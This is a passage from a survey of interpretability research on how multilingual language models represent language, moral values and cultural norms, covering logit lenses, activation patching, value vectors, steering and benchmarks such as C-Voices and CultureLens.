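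The language a lens shows can also depend on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts. A Jacobian lens uses sample texts to estimate how small changes to a middle state affect the final one. They then gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom. From the same hidden state at layer 26, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave "伦敦" (London in Chinese).

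In Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English and one fitted on Chinese disagreed about the top token for 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed for only 1 to 10 per cent. When He and colleagues broke the scores into smaller components, they often found that the same component contributed most to both the English and the Chinese word. This happened in about 60 per cent of the Ministral cases where the top tokens differed. The two readings can therefore rest partly on the same information, which is consistent with a shared concept that has two possible labels.

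### What the Gaussian-mixture probe can miss

The mixture probe can be misleading because its compression step keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, and these may not include the directions that identify a language. In the illustration, the first number could vary widely because prompts involve many concepts, while the third is always 0 or 1. If the first number accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, the probe keeps only that number. The language clouds then overlap and the probe finds a mixture, even though the state still records that the answer should be in Chinese.

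Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found this problem in real models. Anisotropy means that hidden states lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions, so most of their variation may lie along very few directions. The researchers tested 21 models with a related score, the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. In every model with a high score, the 98 per cent rule had kept only two of as many as 5,120 directions at the layer where the score peaked. In these layers, a trained probe limited to the directions the rule kept identified a text's language no better than chance, but with the discarded directions it was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

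Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98 per cent rule, so some of the early mixing they report could be an effect of compression. But no model appears in both studies, and the problem doesn't arise in every model, such as the XGLM models, where the rule kept thousands of directions. Holmström and colleagues recommend a measure based on each state's nearest neighbours. It uses all the directions and predicts how well a model transfers skills between languages, but it measures how much the languages mix, not which of them the model works in.

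Despite these problems, the probes support the claims that the states of English-heavy models such as Llama-2 often lie close to English words in the middle layers, and that a different training mix can weaken this or replace English with another language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports many Chinese tokens in logit-lens readings of Qwen-3, and mostly Japanese ones from the early layers of CAT-Thinking, a model adapted to Japanese. It describes the lens as "suggestive rather than causal evidence". A high English share in a lens reading therefore can't establish that the model uses English to reach its answer, nor can a mixed result from the Gaussian probe establish that the middle layers are neutral.

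### What interventions add

Interventions can resolve some of these disagreements. Activation patching had already shown that the output language and the concept can be changed separately in simple translations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) applied the method to whole sentences in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied in a state from a different sentence that the model had translated well, and the average of all such states. In a fourth version, they added the average difference between successful and failing runs as a steering vector.

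In one set of tests, the successful translation was into English and the failed one was into another language. At layer 16 of Gemma's 34 layers, all four interventions switched many outputs to English, and whether the copied state came from the same sentence made no measurable difference. So the signal that switched the language contained nothing specific to the sentence. At layer 17, the state from the same sentence began to work better than the others.

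The same order appeared in reading questions that Gemma had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the matching state at layer 16 gave 22 per cent correct answers, no better than guessing among four options. Copying it at layer 17 gave 71 per cent, while states from unrelated questions never got much above chance. In the other two models, the English signal also took effect one layer before the content, though the steps were less distinct in Llama-3.1.

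Switches to other languages mostly took effect later, around layers 22 to 24 in Gemma, and often failed. Copying a state changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in at most 44 per cent of cases, and from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8 per cent. The researchers changed only one position in one layer at a time, so these failures may mean that the model also stores the output language elsewhere.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default, and their logit-lens readings broadly support the same order. The English seen through the lens therefore has a counterpart that affects the model's output. But the copied states came from runs that were about to produce English, so they could be expected to make the model write English. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary translation from French into Chinese depends on an English stage. And because the early signal works equally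 well when it comes from an unrelated sentence, it seems to affect the choice of output language and not the meaning. A lens could pick up this tendency to write English at a depth where the content isn't yet available at that position.

### From a decoded word to a value

Suppose that, in the example of the man with the ageing father, a logit lens shows "duty" halfway through the model's answer in Chinese. The word has a single row in the unembedding matrix, which has to cover all its senses. He et al. illustrate this with "bug", which can mean an insect or a software fault. "Duty" can similarly mean a moral obligation or a tax on imports.

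Context usually settles that kind of ambiguity. In Qwen3.5-9B, the decoded word alone didn't reveal which sense was intended, but He and colleagues could identify it about 92 per cent of the time from a small set of components of the word's score.

The word "duty" is ambiguous even in its moral sense, and this ambiguity is harder to resolve. The lens shows the same word for an obligation to move home and for one that a monthly bank transfer would satisfy. A Chinese word would be no more reliable, because the lens could show *xiào* even in a model that had reduced filial piety to a weekly phone call.

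A decoded word would be weak evidence about a model's value judgments. In a study of stereotypes, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 pairs of matching unfinished sentences in English and Swahili. Fewer than half of the pairs led to completions with similar meanings. Completing a sentence about what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini wrote in English that she was "bossy or difficult" and in Swahili that perhaps she had been lucky or had received help. The Swahili prompts were machine translations with some systematic errors, which may account for part of the difference.

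Zhang, Njuguna and Feng suggest two explanations. The models may have separate concepts of social groups in each language, or they may have a shared concept that they express differently depending on the language. They also applied the logit lens to a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and recorded how highly the English word for a group ranked while the model processed Swahili. Even a very high rank for "woman" would fit both explanations, because either a Swahili-specific concept of a woman or a shared one could lie closest to the English word.

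## Whether moral concepts are stored once or separately for each language

In the patching experiments, models could use one representation of "book" or "small" in several languages. Moral concepts may be different, because Chinese and English speakers agree about what a book is but may disagree about what a son owes his father. A model trained on text in both languages could end up with one shared concept of duty or a separate one for each language.

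Most researchers who study this compute a direction for a value in each language and compare them. If a model stores the value once, the directions should be similar, and a direction computed in one language should also work in another. There is evidence for both predictions, but these results can have other causes. Also, a model with a single direction for duty could still give the man with the ageing father different advice in Chinese and in English.

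### Agreement without shared storage

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared one multilingual model, XLM-R, with five monolingual models, one each for Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. All six are encoders, an older type of model that turns text into lists of numbers but doesn't write replies.

They scored actions with MoralDirection, a method other researchers had developed for English. It places verbs with good or bad associations in ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averages the resulting numbers for each verb. It then finds the direction in which the verbs differ most. The sets of questions differ only in the verb, so this direction should run from bad actions to good ones. A very bad action scores about −1 and a very good one about 1.

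For most of the original models, the scores correlated little with human ratings. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore tuned all six models to represent whole sentences, using an English training set and its translations. The scores then correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.86 in every language. The table shows how closely the scores in each language matched the English ones.

| Correlation with English scores | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
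|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the multilingual model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Between single-language models | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

German and Chinese are closer to English in the multilingual model, which may be a sign of interference from English. But Arabic is no closer, and Czech is slightly further away.

The five networks in the second row are separate, so they can't share a stored concept, yet their scores agree almost as well as those of the different languages inside XLM-R. Similar scores therefore don't show that a multilingual model stores moral concepts only once. It could store them separately for each language, and the scores could still agree because people everywhere condemn much the same actions, or because the tuning data came from one English source.

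Training can also make a model represent different languages more similarly. In a shorter paper, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), the same team used a version of XLM-R tuned on parallel sentences, which trains the model to represent a sentence and its translation with similar numbers. Its moral scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 between languages. In the longer paper, the team concludes that such training more or less removes cultural differences from the model.

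A model's moral scores can differ between two languages because it misinterprets text in one of them, so the differences that remain aren't necessarily cultural. When Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles, XLM-R rated the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65 and its English equivalent at −0.69, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It gave "I'll strangle you!" 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. On statements from a moral foundations questionnaire, neither XLM-R nor the single-language models they tested matched the average pattern of answers from people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China.

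### Seven values in sixteen languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) made a much wider comparison using models that write text. They chose seven "value concepts": commonsense morality, deontology (acting on duties and rules), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each concept, they took pairs of English texts from existing datasets, with one text on the positive side of the concept and one on the negative. In one deontology pair, a bus driver says in the positive text that he should drive safely, and in the negative text that he should not pick up passengers if he is running late. They used Google Translate to translate the pairs into 15 other languages.

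The models came from three families with different training mixes:

- Llama-2-chat (7 to 70 billion parameters), about 90 per cent English;
- Qwen-chat (1.8 to 14 billion), mainly English and Chinese, though its developers have not published the exact shares;
- BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion), about 30 per cent English, 16 per cent Chinese and 13 per cent French.

For each value and language, Xu and colleagues computed a value vector from the hidden states at the last token of each text:

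*v = average over pairs of [h(positive text) − h(negative text)]*

They did this at every layer, then tested each vector on new pairs. A text's score is the dot product of the vector and the text's hidden state, which is larger when the hidden state lies further along the vector's direction:

*score = v · h*

*accuracy = pairs in which the positive text has the higher score ÷ all pairs*

These are some of the results for Llama-2-chat-7B, at the layer with the best accuracy. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The model's training data did not include Swahili.

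| Value | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 97.5% | 91.0% | 69.1% |
| Truthfulness | 84.5% | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Fairness | 78.3% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Utilitarianism | 77.3% | 72.2% | 55.3% |

Even the smallest model in the study averaged at least 65 per cent in every language it had been trained on. The middle layers generally did best, and larger models did better than smaller ones. So these models contain information that separates the two sides of each pair in many languages.

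The content of that information depends on the pairs. One pair for utilitarianism contrasts getting free milkshakes with buying a giant cream cheese shake, and the positive text is the more pleasant one. In a pair for fairness, a mother does yard work in one text and cooks in the other, and the positive text is the one that goes against the stereotype. A vector built from such pairs may capture pleasantness or unusual gender roles, and may be of little use for predicting how a model would weigh one person's welfare against another's.

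### English stands apart in Llama-2

Xu and colleagues tested whether the languages share these concepts by measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same value in different languages. The similarity was highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output. Anthropic found a similar pattern in how much features overlap between languages in Claude.

The cosine between two languages' vectors for the same value should be compared with the cosine between vectors for different values. In Llama-2-chat-7B, English and French vectors averaged 0.95 for the same value and 0.54 for different values. Within English, different values averaged 0.56. The seven vectors therefore have a lot in common, perhaps a general difference between texts that people approve of and texts they don't. A cosine of 0.5 between two languages could come entirely from this shared part.

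In the same model, the vectors for languages other than English were generally closer to one another than to the English vectors, although those for French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan were closer to English than the rest. This fits poorly with the English-centred view, because if Llama-2 understood every language through English, we would expect the English vectors to be in the middle of the group.

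The amount of training text in each language explains part of the pattern. In BLOOMZ-7B1, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, English was close to the other well-represented languages. The four languages that stood apart, Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, had the least training text. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model is more likely to represent values differently in two languages when it was trained on much more text in one of them.

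Translation could also have contributed to the gap. The same program translated the texts into the other 15 languages, so they may share a simplified style that the English originals lack. Xu and colleagues argue that translated texts should be closer to English, making the gap more striking. But if the translations also resemble one another, English could stand apart for this reason alone. To check, researchers could write the pairs in Finnish or Chinese and translate them into English.

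Related languages also had more similar value vectors. When Xu and colleagues grouped languages by the amount of training text, the correlation between vector similarity and family relationship in Llama-2-chat-7B was 0.77. This pattern would not appear if each concept were stored once, with no trace of any language. But the vectors could still consist mostly of a shared direction, with a smaller part that reflects grammar and wording.

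### Using one language's vector in another

A more demanding test is to use a vector from one language to sort pairs in another. Xu and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the borrowed vector was at least as accurate as the language's own:

*accuracy(Chinese pairs, English vector) ≥ accuracy(Chinese pairs, Chinese vector)*

Successful transfers in Llama-2 and Qwen mostly went from languages with more training text to languages with less. Llama-2 and BLOOMZ share eight languages, including English. On English pairs, vectors from the other seven languages all matched the English vectors in BLOOMZ-7B1, but none did in any of the three Llama-2 models. English is therefore not always the source of the transfer, and its role seems to depend on the mix of languages in the training data.

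The one-way pattern could mean that Llama-2 handles values in English and passes the results to other languages. But English text may instead give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction, as with the topic vectors used for steering. In Llama-2-chat-7B, about nine in ten successful transfers came from a language with accuracy equal to or higher than the target language's, which is consistent with the second explanation. Still, nearly half of the possible transfers from such languages failed, so the quality of the source vector alone doesn't determine whether a transfer succeeds.

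In a steering test, English vectors could change how Llama-2-chat models behaved in 11 other languages, often about as effectively as those languages' own vectors. This is stronger evidence than cosine similarity because steering intervenes on the model.

All these tests favour finding shared concepts, because the pairs say the same thing in every language and the labels come from the English datasets. If Chinese speakers saw nothing wrong with a text that the English dataset labels negative, its Chinese translation would still count as negative. High accuracy in Chinese therefore shows that the model can separate the translations according to the English labels, but not that it has learned how Chinese speakers would judge them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that translation overlooks cultural differences and leave them to later work.

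### Dilemmas written first in Chinese

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built C-Voices, a dataset of dilemmas originally written in Chinese. They took topics from news reports in *People's Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, and had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 write dilemmas with two possible actions, one that upholds a given value and one that violates it. Two trained students checked the 19,200 dilemmas and kept 14,400. The dataset also includes translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, which students proofread, for a total of 86,400 items.

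The authors describe the twelve values in C-Voices as "Chinese Social Values" rooted in Chinese culture:

- *national:* prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- *societal:* freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
- *personal:* patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

These are the "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party set out at its 2012 congress. The main source Yuemei Xu and colleagues cite for them is Michael Gow's article *The core socialist values of the Chinese dream* (2017). *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same university, defines civility as "the direction of socialist advanced culture".

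C-Voices can therefore show how models handle an official list of values, but not necessarily the values that most Chinese people hold. Filial piety isn't on the list. Several of the values also have close equivalents elsewhere, and the researchers match freedom, equality and justice to single items in Schwartz's theory. But the same word can still mean different things. In one dilemma, the choice that upholds freedom is to approve a resort project that may damage wildlife habitats, because a county should be free to choose how it develops.

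Yuemei Xu and colleagues tested two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which range from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They described each dilemma and the action that upholds the value, then asked the model to rate how much that action resembled its own choice, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much).

The language of the question strongly affected some models' answers. Mistral's average score, reported on a larger scale than its ratings of individual dilemmas, was 63.6 in Chinese, 79.6 in Japanese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. In the resort dilemma, it rated the project 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese stressed protecting natural resources, while the one in Russian stressed freedom of decision and economic growth. The researchers picked this case because it shows the effect clearly. Qwen3-8B was much steadier, with averages between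 89.0 and 93.7 across the four languages.

### Chinese vectors in other languages

Each value vector is again the difference between two average hidden states, this time one for actions that uphold the value and one for actions that violate it. The vectors are scaled to the same length. The researchers added them in the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart, and only when the hidden state already pointed slightly in the vector's direction. Steering the same number of randomly chosen layers had a weaker effect, and steering every layer lowered the scores.

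Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas raised the scores in all five other languages tested. Yuemei Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that languages partly share value-related representations. The result shows that a vector doesn't have to come from English to work in other languages. It is weaker evidence on whether the shared representation is neutral, since a Chinese dilemma could also activate an English-centred concept.

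The size of the steering effects is less certain. One comparison method is listed as raising Llama's score in Russian by 24.7 points, from 81.7 to 106.4, which would be impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

The content of the dilemmas is a bigger problem. The researchers designed the rejected action to put "short-term or personal gain" ahead of the value. Their list of opposing values includes hedonism and extreme individualism (against patriotism), nepotism (against equality and justice) and laziness in government (against dedication). Few people in any country would defend these. A vector that separates the two kinds of action might therefore represent the difference between helping others and helping oneself, which a model could learn from text in any language.

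Some of the opposites on the list are harder to reduce to selfishness. The list opposes freedom to extreme collectivism and over-regulation, and the rule of law to "breakthrough and innovation". But the effects of steering on other tests suggest that the vectors have a large general component. Vectors from C-Voices made answers to a Chinese safety test less harmful. On an English dataset about values, the largest gains were for friendliness and integrity, while results for democracy got slightly worse.

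One way to test this would be to compute a general direction *g* from ordinary stories about selfish and unselfish people, with length 1, and remove it from each value vector:

*remainder = v − (v · g) g*

The evidence that the languages share a concept of patriotism would be much stronger if the remainder of the Chinese patriotism vector still raised support for patriotic choices in Spanish, and raised it more than it raised support for honest or friendly ones.

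### Neurons for justice and patriotism

Value vectors use the whole hidden state, but Hu and colleagues looked for individual neurons. They used C-Voice, an earlier dataset with a similar name that covers the same twelve values in English and Chinese. They studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B with the entropy method that other researchers have used to find language and culture neurons. A neuron counts as value-specific if it is active mainly on texts about one or a few of the values.

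They then set these neurons to zero and asked the models how strongly they supported each action. Switching off the neurons for a value usually reduced support for that value more than for most others, which suggests the method found neurons with fairly specific effects. The neurons selected with Chinese text had a larger effect than those selected with English text.

Justice and the rule of law shared many neurons in both languages, and switching off the neurons for one also affected support for the other. The pattern of overlap between values was similar in English and Chinese, but the overlap was greater in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because Chinese has richer meanings and a more flexible vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that they selected 2 per cent of neurons for Chinese and only 1.5 per cent for English, so we would expect more overlap in Chinese even if the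 model handled both languages in the same way.

This overlap is between different values within one language. Whether the model stores justice once depends on the overlap between the English neurons for justice and the Chinese ones:

*share in common = neurons in both sets ÷ neurons in the English set*

If the researchers had picked 1.5 per cent of neurons at random for English and 2 per cent for Chinese, about 2 per cent of the English set would also be in the Chinese set. A much higher overlap for justice would be evidence of a shared store, and an overlap near 2 per cent would be evidence of separate ones. Similar patterns within each language don't show whether the store is shared. Two separate sets of neurons could both link justice to the rule of law, because people write about these concepts together in both languages.

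The neurons may also respond to topics rather than values. The texts used to find them contain a story, both possible actions and an explanation of why one is right. A neuron that responds to words about courts and contracts would be selected for the rule of law, whichever action the text favoured. A value vector partly avoids this problem, because subtracting one action from the other removes much of their shared topic.

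Hu and colleagues also found that the models' answers supported patriotism more, and prosperity and dedication less, when the questions were in Chinese. This could mean that the models have different concepts of patriotism in the two languages, or that they have one concept and Chinese text gives it more weight.

### More detailed work in English

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent moral foundations such as care and authority in distinguishable ways, and that steering a model along the directions for these foundations predictably changes its moral responses. The study was done in English, so it does not show whether a direction for authority computed from English text would also steer responses in Chinese.

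Authority would be a good foundation to test because it covers both filial piety and loyalty to institutions. A model might represent both with a single direction in English but use a separate direction for each in Chinese. It might also use two directions in both languages, but researchers would miss the second English direction if their English texts about authority were mostly about bosses and police officers.

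Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied how much it takes to change a model's moral choice. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. They then changed one detail: they spelled out the good consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. They measured the change as

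*shift = probability of breaking the rule in the new version − probability in the original*

Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, so the models' answers moved somewhat toward breaking the rule. People in a small survey shifted most when the victims were family, while the average model shifted most when the text stated the consequences explicitly. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also didn't predict whether its answers would shift as theirs did when the dilemmas changed.

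The researchers found an internal direction for this sensitivity and could steer models along it to make them more or less responsive to context. Their three changes were to the situation, not the language of the prompt, but the results still show why a direction isn't enough to predict a verdict. A model may represent the rule against killing in much the same way in both versions of the hostage dilemma, yet reach a different verdict because the new detail moved the decision past a threshold.

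### One direction, two verdicts

The score at which a model's advice changes could also differ between languages. In a hypothetical model, a single direction represents filial duty in both Chinese and English, and the case of the man with the ageing father scores 0.4 on it in both languages. The model advises him to move home if the score is above a threshold that depends on the language.

| | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
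|---|---|---|
| Score for filial duty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Threshold for "move home" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Advice | Move home | Stay where he is |

The model applies the same concept to the same case in both languages but reaches opposite verdicts. The tests used to show that concepts are shared would not detect this difference. The cosine between the two directions is 1. If a similar man with a healthy father scores 0.1, the direction ranks the two cases with perfect accuracy in both languages. Steering the score upward would also make "move home" more likely in both.

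The different thresholds don't have to be stored anywhere as such. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a part *c* for the case and a part *ℓ* for the language, as in the experiments on "book". Its score is then

*v · h = v · c + v · ℓ*

If the case contributes 0.4 in both languages, and the language part adds 0.1 in Chinese and subtracts 0.1 in English, the totals are 0.5 in Chinese and 0.3 in English. A single threshold of 0.4 then gives "move home" in Chinese and "stay" in English, the same result as in the table.

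The formula for a value vector removes exactly this kind of difference, because both texts in a pair are in the same language:

*[c(positive) + ℓ] − [c(negative) + ℓ] = c(positive) − c(negative)*

A language could shift every judgment towards duty without changing the value vectors. A model with the same vector in Chinese and English could therefore still give systematically different advice in the two languages.

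The C-Voices results could reflect something like this. Chinese vectors worked in other languages, which suggests a shared direction. Mistral's support for the values was also much lower in Chinese than in Russian, suggesting different starting points or thresholds. But Mistral's developers trained it mainly on English, so it may also have understood the Chinese dilemmas less well or used the rating scale differently.

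To measure the thresholds, researchers could write versions of the man's question in which his father needs more and more help, from carrying the shopping to constant nursing care. They could record the score for filial duty in each version and find the score at which the advice changes in each language. If the advice changed at the same score, the two languages would share both the direction and the threshold. If the model advised the man to move home in Chinese when his father only needed help with the shopping, but in English only when his father needed constant care, it could have one concept of filial duty and still apply it by two standards.

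## Whether the shared part carries Anglophone norms

To determine whose norms a shared concept of filial duty carries, researchers have to compare the model's answers, or its hidden states, with the norms of particular societies. Comparing value vectors across languages isn't enough, because the Chinese and English vectors could be identical and both encode an American ranking of a son's obligations.

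### Advice with no country attached

Arif and colleagues made the widest comparison of this kind that also examines the models' internals. Their benchmark, CultureLens, takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS. They used a language model to write a situation for each of 9,261 norms from 75 countries, without mentioning the country. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. The norm comes from Indonesia, where hosts put a present aside and open it later. The researchers then used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B to generate advice for the host, and two other models to rate whether the advice fitted the norm.

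When the prompt named no country, the models' advice favoured Anglophone norms by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced this to 7 to 9 points. The gap between the five English-speaking countries and the other 70 was also much smaller when the models only had to pick one of two responses. On that task, with no country named, the gap was 8 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen, and Gemma did slightly better on the other 70 countries. So the models often recognised a norm that they would not have suggested themselves.

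The researchers read 45 answers that went against the local norm, and all but one recommended something specific. The typical advice was to be direct, punctual and egalitarian, for example by calling a colleague by their first name, treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional, or giving everyone's opinion equal weight whatever their age.

The models sometimes treated these habits as universal. In Samoa, most people point with their chin. When the prompt stated this norm without naming Samoa, Gemma answered that it was false and that people typically point with a finger. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma accepted the norm. When a norm from outside the English-speaking countries went against a model's default, the models followed it in 61 to 67 per cent of cases if the prompt didn't name the country, and in 88 to 92 per cent if it did.

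Naming the country doesn't always produce firm advice. In a sample of 60 answers that partly fitted the norm of a named country, 14 mentioned the local practice as one option and left the choice to the individual. Most of these concerned family obligations or hierarchy. For example, an answer to the man with the ageing father could list moving home as something he might consider.

The choice of norms may exaggerate the gap. If the Cultural Atlas mainly records foreign habits that would surprise an Australian reader, its norms for Indonesia or Samoa will differ from Anglophone ones more often than everyday life there does.

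### How far a country's name moves the hidden state

Arif and colleagues also measured the default inside the models. They ran each question with and without a sentence naming the country, and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. They used one layer near the middle of each model. The measure is

*shift = h(with the country) − h(without the country)*

*size of the shift = length of the shift ÷ length of h(without the country)*

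Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and naming Indonesia changes it from (3, 4) to (3, 6). The original state has length 5 and the shift, (0, 2), has length 2, so the size is 2/5, or 0.4. The researchers averaged the sizes over all the questions for each country, then ranked the 75 countries by their averages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the United States (1 = smallest shift) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
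| Rank of the United Kingdom | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank of New Zealand | 5 | 31 | 11 |
| US shift ÷ average shift for the 70 other countries | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between a country's shift and its gain from being named | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The "gain" in the last row is how much more often the advice fits a country's norms when the prompt names that country. Countries with larger shifts tended to gain more, even when the researchers left out the five English-speaking countries (correlations of 0.40 to 0.59). The shift therefore reflects something relevant to the advice. The default also seems to be more American than Anglophone, since New Zealand ranks far from the top in Gemma.

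Arif and colleagues conclude that a model given no country already behaves as if it had been given the United States. Their results show only that the United States is the closest of the 75 countries to the default. In Qwen, naming the United States still moves the model's internal state 73 per cent as far as naming an average country outside the Anglophone group. Part of that movement must come from adding any sentence at all, and testing a sentence with no cultural content, such as "This interaction takes place on a Tuesday", would show how much. The results are also correlational and come from a single position in the text.

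When the prompt names a country, the hidden states contain more than a copy of American norms. The researchers compared distances between countries in the hidden states with distances in the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as family, religion and authority. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. They fell only to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44 after the researchers controlled for geography.

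All the CultureLens prompts are in English, so they can show an Anglophone default only for English prompts. Someone who asks in English about a colleague's mistakes without mentioning a country may well live in an English-speaking one, so American etiquette is a reasonable guess. A man who asks in Chinese about his father gives the model a different clue about where he lives, and he may not get Anglophone advice.

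### Changing only the language

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested whether the language of a prompt is enough to get a model to give the local answer. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the colour of most pumpkins there. The model had the local fact but didn't use it until the question mentioned the country.

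To measure this, the researchers wrote questions with two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak the prompt's language. One question asks whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They used Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali as well as English, and defined

*gap = P(local answer | English question with "I live in Turkey") − P(local answer | Turkish question)*

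Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bengali in an 8-billion-parameter Aya model, even though its developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points in Gemma-2-27B compared with 35 in Gemma-2-9B, and 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B compared with 37 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

The formula changes two things at once, because the first question is in English and the second isn't. Some of the gap could come from the models' weaker Turkish. But the researchers also put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, before the translated question. This greatly reduced the gap in every model and language, so the models must have understood most of the questions well enough to answer them.

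The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B chose the local answer. For the United States, the prompts are in English and the local answer is the American one.

| | Language alone | With a vector from the other cultures | With the culture's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
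| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

In the first column, where the prompt gave only the language, Gemma chose the local answer slightly more often than the American one. Even in English, it chose the American answer only 60 per cent of the time. A model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent, because the researchers averaged over both orders. At least for Gemma, these answers are better described as undecided than as American.

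Other work does find a Western bias in responses to non-English prompts. Naous and Xu, in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, describe a strong preference for Western entities when models work in non-Western languages, and they study it with 58,086 Arab and Western entities. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reports cultural bias in Chinese too, and describes an earlier study in which models often called non-Western cultures "traditional" but rarely used the word for Western ones. A preference for Western names or foods does not establish that models apply Western norms to moral questions, such as what a son owes his parents.

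### A direction from the default to the local answer

For the middle columns of the table, Veselovsky and colleagues steered Gemma while it answered prompts that named no country. They computed the steering vectors from prompts that state the country and the same prompts without it. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked in the other languages, and subtracting them made the answers more American.

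The researchers had first used activation patching to find the right layers. They copied the hidden state from a Russian question into the English version of the same question. The options had letters in the Russian prompt and numbers in the English one, so a patch that only carried over the Russian answer would have produced a letter. Patching between layers 23 and 30 instead made the English run more likely to give the number of the local answer. Stating the country had a stronger effect than changing the language, but in the same layers, so the two seem to feed into the same process.

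The vector in the second column of figures averages the vectors of all the cultures except the one being tested. It still helped, which could mean that the model has a general direction towards "whatever is local here". It could also be a direction away from American answers, since one of the two options was always American. The last row of the table is evidence against that, because a vector made from the Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish prompts made Gemma choose the American answer more often in English. The researchers also found a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture, but they still call the evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

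These results fit better with a shared space that contains several societies' answers than with one that contains only Anglophone answers. But all the questions concern names, cities and cultural facts rather than moral judgments, and local knowledge of names may be easier to activate than local views about duty.

Stating the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering added local details with less of this effect. If the same is true of moral advice, a man who writes "I live in China" might get advice to go home based on a stereotype of the dutiful son, whatever he has said about his family.

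### The culture a model settles on first

A model may give the right answer for one culture after its earlier layers favoured another culture's answer. On the question about the Japanese school year, for instance, Llama-2 gave the Japanese month, but its middle layers had favoured the American one. In *CulTrace* (earlier titled *Entangled in Representations*), Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

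A logit lens gives one token at a time. Yu and colleagues instead trained a second language model to take a hidden state as input and answer questions about it in sentences. They trained a separate version for each layer and asked each one questions such as "What is the assistant thinking about?"

One question was about snacks in South Korean shopping malls. The descriptions of the first few layers were unrelated to the question. They mentioned a snack at layer 8, a Japanese snack at layers 10 to 14, and a Korean snack from layer 18. The model's answer, a filled pancake called *hotteok*, appeared at layer 22.

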